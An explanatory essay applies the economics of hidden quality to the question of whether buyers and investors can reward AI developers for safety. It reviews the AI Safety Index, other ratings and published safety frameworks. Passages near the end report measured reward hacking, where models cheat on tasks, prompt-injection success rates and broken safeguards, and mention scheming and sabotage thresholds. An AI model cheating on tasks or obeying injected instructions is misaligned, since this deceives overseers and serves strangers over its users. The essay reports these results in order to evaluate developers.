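# Whether consumers and investors can identify and reward the AI developers that take safety most seriously

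## What buyers and investors need to know, and why it is hard to see

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Several of them warn that their own later models could help someone make mass-casualty weapons, or could escape human control. Writers on AI call the prospect of such harm catastrophic risk. Some customers and savers would like their money to go to the developers that work hardest to reduce this risk, much as other people look for fair-trade coffee or keep tobacco shares out of their pensions. They first have to identify those developers, and the developers know far more about their own safety work than any buyer does. For more than fifty years, economists have studied markets where sellers know more than buyers, and much of what they found applies here.

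### What taking safety seriously means

For a buyer with this aim, a developer takes safety seriously if it is willing to make sacrifices to reduce serious harm to others. It might delay a release by months, turn down a contract, use computing time for testing instead of the next product, or give an outsider the power to block its decisions. A company that does only what it would have done for profit anyway may be a decent business, but a buyer who rewards it for safety gets no extra safety for the money.

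Politeness, privacy and reliability are different from safety. They benefit the customer, so ordinary competition already rewards them. A company can sell a chatbot that declines crude jokes, deletes its logs each night and does arithmetic correctly, yet fail to protect the model from theft. A model that reliably follows instructions will probably do less accidental damage, but these qualities are weak evidence of how a developer treats people who never use its product.

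A developer that makes sacrifices for safety also doesn't necessarily make the world safer on balance. When Vox visited Anthropic in July 2023, co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that safety research needs experiments on the most advanced models, which in practice means building them. But building them may speed up the danger, and someone who finds that worry decisive will think no frontier developer deserves a reward, however careful it is. Comparing developers is useful only to people who expect the models to arrive anyway, or who think it matters who builds them.

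### Who the developers are, and what a person can buy

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. Researchers who thought OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely left it to found Anthropic in 2021, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that it set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private, though The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest expected date for a listing. Investors can buy into Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, only through Alphabet, and into Meta's models only as part of a social media company. xAI, the maker of Grok, belongs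 to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mistral, in France, is private. Among the leading Chinese firms, DeepSeek is private, while Alibaba is a listed retail and cloud group that also builds models.

Most of these companies sell subscriptions or metered access. Mistral and the Chinese firms also publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so someone who runs one at home may never pay its developer. Shareholders are even harder to link to a single developer. Anthropic's prospectus included plans to place shares privately with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so an Alphabet shareholder can end up owning a little of two rival developers. Many people hold shares in several developers without having chosen any of them. Marta Khomyn, writing on the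 AI listings in October 2026, points out that index funds and pensions have already made AI risk hard for most investors to avoid.

### A quality that users never see

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a chair before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Its typical case was repairs, where the car runs again but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) collects evidence that sellers take advantage of this. One Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

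*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al., 2011) describes a second strand of work, which defines a credence good more loosely as one whose qualities are expensive to judge even after purchase. This definition fits chatbots better, because the first strand assumes that customers don't know what they need, which is not really the chatbot user's problem.

Buyers can see almost nothing of how a frontier developer handles safety, even after using its model. Before a release, the company decides which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to look, how well to guard the weights against theft, and whether the results are good enough to go ahead. A model whose maker skipped the tests will help with a cover letter just as well as one whose maker ran them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks with access to confidential material, describes developers' safety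 practices as largely opaque to insurers and investors as well as users. Most outside assessments rely on public information, and when an assessor does get internal access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what is disclosed.

Waiting to see what happens does not help much either, because experience settles the question too late to be useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer has a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance, and that an observer starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be careless or careful. A year without a disaster raises the observer's confidence that the company is careful from 50% to about 50.2%. Ten such years raise it to about 52%.

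Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers in a credence market can still behave honestly under certain conditions. One is that customers can either verify what the seller did or hold the seller liable for a bad result. A mechanic's customer can check a repair by asking for the old part back, but a subscriber to an AI service has no similar way to check the developer's safety work. Liability is limited by the size of the possible damage, which, as Khomyn notes, insurers may be unable to cover.

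Customers also have less reason to demand safety when the harm falls on other people. Someone burned by a faulty toaster has good reason to look for a better one, but if a stolen model helps someone start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be people who never bought it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) distinguishes this problem from customers' inability to learn how safe a product is, which gives companies an incentive to spend too little on safety. Harm to people who are not customers is a negative externality, a cost that falls outside the sale, and even perfect information would not by itself make a selfish customer pay to prevent it. Khomyn makes the same point about developers, arguing that each company bears only a fraction of the cost of a failure but keeps the rewards of moving fast.

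The 2019 paper adds that developers may themselves be wrong about how safe their products are, a complication that most accounts of hidden quality leave out. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. A buyer therefore can't expect a developer to know for certain whether its models are safe, but can find out what the developer gives up to learn how safe they are and to limit the damage if it is wrong.

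### What hidden quality does to a market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic argument, a lemon being a bad used car. Suppose the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 3*x*/2, so every car ought to sell. But only the owners know *x*. At a price *p* (up to 2), owners are willing to sell only if *x* is at most *p*, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is then worth 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. A higher price brings out better cars, but the average car is still worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars sell.

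AI subscriptions sell well because buyers can judge whether a model is useful, but a developer's care is hard to sell because buyers can't see it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that good testing and security cost $3 a month per subscriber, and subscribers would pay $4 more for a developer that provided them. If only one of two developers does, and nobody outside can tell which, subscribers will pay either of them $2 extra, half of the $4. The careful developer loses $1 on each subscriber and the careless one gains $2. If the careful developer gives up, the extra payment eventually drops to zero, and buyers can no longer get something they valued at more than it cost. Akerlof's explanation is that good quality raises the average for the whole group of sellers, so the returns go mainly to the group and not to the seller who provided it. He also counts the honest business that dishonesty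 drives away as one of its costs. In AI, the corresponding practice is safetywashing, or presenting ordinary or empty measures as progress on safety.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people cope with hidden quality in AI products. Participants worked through ten rounds of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants who saw no information about the systems relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned slowly. Showing one of two quality scores helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. When participants saw both scores, they avoided the bad systems but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were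 right 90% of the time.

This is encouraging, because it suggests that a grade or label can be useful even if it is incomplete. But the participants had three advantages that a buyer of safety lacks. The hidden quality in the experiment was accuracy, the participants themselves suffered the consequences of a bad choice, and the scores were true.

### When an action tells the careful from the careless

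Buyers who cannot see a quality can look for behaviour that is worthwhile only for sellers who have it. Spence (1973) modelled this in *Job Market Signaling*, using employers who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones. Good workers are worth 2 to the employer and poor ones 1. An amount *y* of education costs a poor worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker will not get the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and a good worker will if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2, and education then separates the two groups perfectly, even though it teaches them nothing.

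The general rule is short. Let *b* be the benefit of being thought serious, and let *c*(serious) and *c*(careless) be what the action costs each kind of developer. The action separates them only if

*c*(serious) < *b* < *c*(careless).

An action that meets this condition is a costly signal. Suppose, for illustration, that a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to a developer in customers, recruits and goodwill.

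If publishing a pledge to put safety first costs any developer $1 million in staff time and would earn it $100 million, developers that take safety seriously and those that don't will both publish one. The pledge therefore doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Suppose developers can choose to give an independent body the power to block any new model. A serious developer would have held back most of the models that the body would stop, so the veto costs it only some extra delay, say $40 million. A careless developer would have sold all of them, so it loses $300 million. If being recognized as safe is worth $100 million to each developer, the serious one accepts the veto and the careless one refuses, and an outsider can tell them apart without reading any test results.

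An expensive signal helps a buyer tell two developers apart only if it costs them different amounts because of how seriously each takes safety. A buyer learns nothing from an advertising campaign about responsibility that costs either developer $90 million, because both would run it for a benefit of $100 million. A veto that the developer can quietly override also fails this test, because the careless developer's cost falls back towards zero.

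The condition also depends on *b*. If safety-minded buyers became so numerous that the reputation was worth $400 million, the careless developer would accept the veto too, despite the lost sales. The public would still benefit from the veto, but accepting it would no longer be evidence that a developer takes safety seriously. With a hollow signal, the same growth in demand would only lead to more imitation. This is a reason to prefer signals that reduce harm directly, unlike the schooling in Spence's example.

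Employers in Spence's model also have an advantage over AI buyers because they eventually learn how productive their recruits are and can correct mistaken beliefs about diplomas. Without similar feedback, buyers could believe for years that some badge or committee marks out the careful developers when it doesn't. They therefore have to work out for themselves why an action would be harder for a careless company to take than for a careful one.

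### Exit, voice and what a reward needs

Someone who has formed a view of the developers can act on it in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in 1970. A customer exits by cancelling or switching, and an investor by selling. Voice means trying to change the company without leaving it, through complaints, letters, talks or votes. Exit is easy and managers feel its effects, but it gives them little information about what was wrong. Voice gives them that information but takes more effort. Subscribing to a developer's service or buying its shares works the same way as exit, but in the developer's favour.

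Rewarding a developer for safety works only if buyers can tell developers apart, enough buyers act on the difference, and the developer attributes the gain to safety.

Buyers do not all need to be experts to tell developers apart. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models a credence market, in which consumers cannot observe a certain quality of a product before or after purchase, but an activist supplies information about it. In the model, firms can come to differ on that quality because the activist's information changes what consumers buy. Published grades could supply similar information about AI developers. The result is theoretical, though, and the activist has to know something that buyers do not, which is harder when most assessors work from public documents.

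Whether enough people act depends partly on how much they care about strangers. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, measure this as the weight λ, from 0 to 1, that a person puts on the welfare of others. In their example, a doctor gains 20 from a vaccination that costs her 30 and spares other people harm worth 100. She goes ahead if 20 + 100λ is more than 30, which is true for any λ above 0.1. A boycott requires a much higher λ, because one person's cancelled subscription has little effect on the company and selfish customers buy part of what the boycotters give up. In the model, only people whose λ is above a cutoff join. If even the most public-spirited people are unwilling to pay most of the cost of cleaning up by themselves, nobody joins and no company changes.

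Voice works much better in the model. When a majority of shareholders care even slightly and hold many different shares, they vote for the clean option because each of them loses very little by it. These results concern pollution and rest on generous assumptions, including a binding vote and a harm whose size everyone knows. The model also leaves out people who boycott on principle, whatever the effect, and who could make a boycott larger than it predicts.

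The link to safety is the easiest of the three to overlook. WGCU reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 grew by 1,300% to $16.3 billion, and The Paypers attributes the company's growth to demand for the Claude models, above all its coding tool. OpenAI told investors that price cuts on its cheaper models had raised usage. Amid changes this large, a developer can't distinguish a few thousand people who changed subscriptions over safety from a few thousand who wanted better code or a lower bill. A manager who can't see that safety produced a gain has no reason to spend more on it, however large the gain. Customers and investors who want the developer to make the connection will have to say that safety was their reason, which means using some voice even when they rely mainly on exit.

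## Using published safety rankings

Several organizations grade AI developers on safety, which saves buyers from reading hundreds of pages about each company. The most comprehensive of these rankings is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Like the activist in Feddersen and Gilligan's model, the institute gives buyers information they could not easily gather themselves. It also hopes to change what companies do by "creating reputational pressure" to meet higher standards.

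### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or outcome, and sorted them into six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers the tests for dangerous abilities that a company ran on its current models, and whether outsiders could check them.
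- Current harms (nine) covers scores on safety benchmarks, known incidents, user privacy, watermarks and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four) covers a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
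- Information sharing (ten) covers what a company discloses about its models and incidents, which voluntary codes it has joined, and how it lobbies on safety laws.

Most of the evidence came from public sources, such as research papers, news reports and the documents that companies publish with new models. The institute also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions about practices they rarely disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven volunteer reviewers. Six are academics, and the seventh founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

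Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains closest to their own expertise. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer could decide that outside testing mattered more than a bug bounty. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weights a domain's indicators equally, one governance indicator counts for about 4.2% of the total and one information-sharing indicator for about 1.7%.

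An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or taken off for a minus. The published letters appear to be rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ although it is only 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because it is 0.02 short of a C+. (One passage in the institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its tables have a C.)

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
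|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
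| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some news reports got the order wrong, so it is worth checking against the institute's own table. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* has the same mistake.

### Changing the weights

The overall score weights the six domains equally, but many buyers would not. Someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk may care a great deal about risk assessment and existential safety, and very little about watermarks.

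Anyone can redo the sum with their own priorities. Turn each letter into its number *g*, choose a weight *w* for each domain so that the weights add up to 1, and calculate

score = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*₆*g*₆.

With equal weights, Anthropic's letter grades average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55, a little below its official 2.66 because the letters leave out the fractions. If only risk assessment and existential safety count, Anthropic gets (2.3 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.80. OpenAI has the same grades in both domains, so Anthropic loses its lead and the two companies tie.

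| Developer | All six domains equally | Risk assessment and existential safety only | Current harms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 1.80 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.80 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 1.7 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

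The tie hides small differences in both directions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives OpenAI's exact score for risk assessment as 2.54, the highest of the nine. Anthropic's C+ means it scored at least 2.3. Anthropic is ahead on existential safety, where a D+ could be anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7. The letter grades aren't precise enough to show which company is ahead on the two domains combined.

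OpenAI would overtake Anthropic on the Index as a whole only if risk assessment had more than two-thirds of the total weight, assuming the other five domains keep equal weights. Risk assessment is the one domain where OpenAI is ahead, by at most 0.24. Anthropic's overall lead is 0.38, so if OpenAI leads by the full 0.24 on risk assessment, Anthropic's average lead across the other five domains is (6 × 0.38 + 0.24) / 5, or about 0.50. OpenAI then comes first only if the weight on risk assessment, *w*, satisfies 0.24*w* > 0.50(1 − *w*). If OpenAI's lead on risk assessment is smaller, the required weight is higher.

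Lower in the ranking, the order depends more on which categories are counted. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai come close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind if only current harms count, while Meta falls well behind them. One reviewer called Meta notorious for problems with children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding. xAI rises from seventh to fifth on risk assessment and existential safety, but only because the companies it passes have an F in both.

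No weighted average can treat an issue as a dealbreaker, because good grades make up for bad ones. Anthropic has the best grade for current harms, even though reviewers in that domain criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) focuses on that contrast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Buyers who refuse to fund military AI will have to look at each company's contracts, whatever its average grade.

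### What other ratings measure

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, studies the narrower question of how well published safety frameworks commit companies to managing risk. For SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible. Each criterion has its own weight, so readers can see where a company gained or lost points, which they can't do when reviewers choose the weights privately.

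SaferAI's mid-2025 ratings gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of the companies better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. The ratings were updated in July 2026, so buyers should check the current figures before relying on these. The ratings assess companies' safety frameworks, which are sets of promises, so a company gets no credit for doing more than it promised.

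Stanford researchers built the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much developers disclose about foundation models, the large models that other products build on. They check whether a developer has published each of a long list of facts about the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The Future of Life Institute cites the October 2023 and May 2024 editions as a baseline for transparency across the industry. The index includes details about data and labour that safety ratings mostly leave out. But it rewards openness about a practice whether or not the practice is good, so a high score shows that outsiders can examine a company's practices, but they still have to judge those practices themselves.

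Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch graded companies on preventing catastrophic risk and published the weight it gave each category. In the July 2025 version (AI Lab Watch, 2025), risk assessment counted for 27% of the total and preventing scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) for 21%. Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Google DeepMind finished ahead of OpenAI mainly because it did more to support safety research. Stein-Perlman has not updated the site, or his companion site on companies' safety claims, since September 2025. Neither is a guide to current models, but the AI Lab Watch weights are still a useful starting point for someone choosing their own.

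Newer trackers test the models themselves. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on xAI's and Google's did not. Two more trackers followed on 1 December.

The first, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The score combines five evaluations and gives refusals more weight. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and leaves out questions of judgement such as bias.

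The second ranking comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, and covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that different companies lead on different tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. It cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind.

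A company can't improve these test results by publishing a better policy, which is an advantage over grading its documents. But competition would reward some of this work anyway, since customers don't want an agent that cheats or takes orders from strangers. A model's refusal to help with a weapon is closer to what a safety-minded buyer wants to pay for. Testing a finished model also can't show whether its developer would have delayed the release if the results had been bad.

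### How far to trust the rankings

The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI (in mid-2025) and AI Lab Watch all put Anthropic first, but they disagree about the order of the other developers. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind second, while the other two put OpenAI second. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute placed Google DeepMind far above Meta. Some of this disagreement may be because the ratings come from different years.

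The rankings' agreement about Anthropic is also weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. It also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research in the existential safety domain. The reviewers did their own grading, but a mistake in the shared evidence could affect more than one ranking.

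The reviewers' discretion is harder to check because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose a C or that some chose an A and others an F. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a B to a C, the domain average would fall by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. That would be enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but it would take about nine such changes to remove Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A preference that all the reviewers share is a bigger concern because it could shift many grades at once.

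The reviewers have strong views. One of them, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", and another, David Krueger, called their lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute also runs campaigns, including one called Protect What's Human. These views probably lower every company's grade more than they change the order of the ranking.

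However, a few indicators reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a careful developer might decline to sign it. Another is whether the company completed the institute's survey. If all ten information-sharing indicators count equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them adds only about 0.07 to the overall score, so neither can explain the large gaps in the table.

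The larger problem is that companies control most of the evidence. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices secret. It could not assess how much the companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments because they answer mainly to regulators. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain to make the comparison fairer.

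Two of the six domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, depend heavily on documents and disclosure, which a careless company can imitate with little effort. Without those two, the letter grades average 2.3 for Anthropic, 1.9 for OpenAI, 1.75 for Google DeepMind and 0.8 for Meta, so the top four stay in the same order. In some cases the reviewers also looked beyond the documents. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops someone from criticizing it. They were less strict about broken promises, and Anthropic kept the best grade for its framework even though it had weakened its commitment to pause development.

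The grades are also getting old. The Index stopped collecting evidence before the security incidents at leading developers in the summer of 2026, and several companies have released more capable models since. Someone choosing a developer in December should treat the Index as a description of the companies in early June and look separately at what they have done since.

Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the Index's method penalizes open-weight models (Boursorama, *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). Businesses that download such a model decide how to deploy it and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also said that it complies with the EU's AI law. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but the company had not answered the questionnaire.

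Mistral's objection is partly valid for indicators about controls that a company runs on its own servers, but it doesn't explain the other grades. An open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders test a model before release. The three Chinese companies also publish many open-weight models, and all scored higher than Mistral. In iAfrica, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, also argued for testing open-weight models, because a business that hosts one itself needs to know that it behaves reasonably well by default.

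### What a ranking can settle

Rankings are most useful for separating companies whose scores are far apart. The widest gap on the Index between companies ranked next to each other is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind remain the top three under every weighting in the table above, and they were also the top three on AI Lab Watch. A buyer can reasonably conclude that, as far as outsiders can see, these three do more about catastrophic risk than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

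The case for choosing one developer over another is weaker within the top three. Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI under most changes in the weights, but its lead is based on evidence from before June, and the two companies tie on the domains closest to catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is smaller, at 0.27, and AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI a year earlier, so that gap is a poor reason to switch subscriptions.

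A ranking also doesn't show whether the best company is safe enough, since one would come first even if all nine were reckless. The reviewers' comments on the leading companies are more informative about this than the companies' positions. OpenAI leads on risk assessment, yet it told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the nine ran trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause real harm. On existential safety, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", but placed them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. A buyer who requires at least a C in every domain would reject all nine companies, because the highest grade for existential safety is a D+.

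## Reading a safety framework

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework and xAI a D. Readers can look for the reasons in the frameworks themselves, since all five leading US developers publish one. Most of the text describes aims and methods, and much less of it consists of promises. Six questions help a reader find the promises and judge how firm they are.

1. Which capability triggers action? A good answer names something a model can do, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. Nobody can say exactly when a model has reached "severe risk".
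2. How does the company measure that capability? If it chooses a test and a pass mark in advance, it has less room for a convenient verdict than if it promises to weigh the evidence.
3. Which safeguard must then be in place, and by when? A safeguard that the company needs only before release does nothing about a model that staff already use, or that a thief could copy.
4. Who decides whether the safeguard is good enough? An executive with a launch date to meet has a reason to say yes.
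5. Who outside the company checks? Outsiders need access to the evidence and the freedom to publish what they find.
6. How can the company change the document? If managers can delete a promise next month, it tells readers little about what the company will do next year.

A strong answer to one question doesn't make up for a weak answer to another. For example, a company's promise to stop training at some threshold is worth little if the company alone judges whether a model has reached it.

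### What the frameworks promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. They cover models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones, models that could carry out serious sabotage, and models that automate research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

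The industry column in Anthropic's framework lists recommendations, which readers can easily mistake for promises. At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters on dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. For the industry, it recommends stricter security that would probably hold off even well-funded attackers, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own.

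Anthropic gives little advance detail about how it will test for most of the thresholds, but it is more specific about automated research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, meaning two years' progress happens in one, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, so double the pace would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

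This threshold is unusually precise, but it was still hard to agree on whether the models had crossed it. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then studied the confidential version of Anthropic's analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards "not yet".

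On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Some of the forecasts remain confidential, so readers cannot see all the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decisions. They approve each risk report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the board. The company needs approval from the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

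Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that the public can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. A separate yearly check by a third party covers only procedure.

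Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Two of them changed the definition of the automated-research threshold, the second a week before the date that METR assessed. Under the July wording, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". This explanation is believable, and anyone can see the change in the public log. But readers have to check which definition was in force when the company announced a result.

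OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) has a simpler structure. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity.

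The weak point is the third question. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published soon after the change, praised the clearer structure and the attention to models that OpenAI uses internally. But it objected that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Without that, "safeguard" could mean a filter that stops 60% of dangerous requests or one that stops 99.9%.

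The last column of the table below gives the Future of Life Institute reviewers' verdicts on the other three frameworks, as of June 2026.

| Question | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Google DeepMind includes manipulation and misalignment; Meta includes loss of control; xAI has "no AI R&D data" |
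| How measured? | Few tests fixed in advance; for research, "double the rate of progress" | Tests compared with descriptions of "High" and "Critical" | Google DeepMind and Meta should make thresholds "measurable"; xAI's tests have "gaping holes" |
| Which safeguard? | At least "ASL-3 protections" for weapons; stricter measures are "recommendations" | Before release at "High", during development too at "Critical" | At xAI, "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions" |
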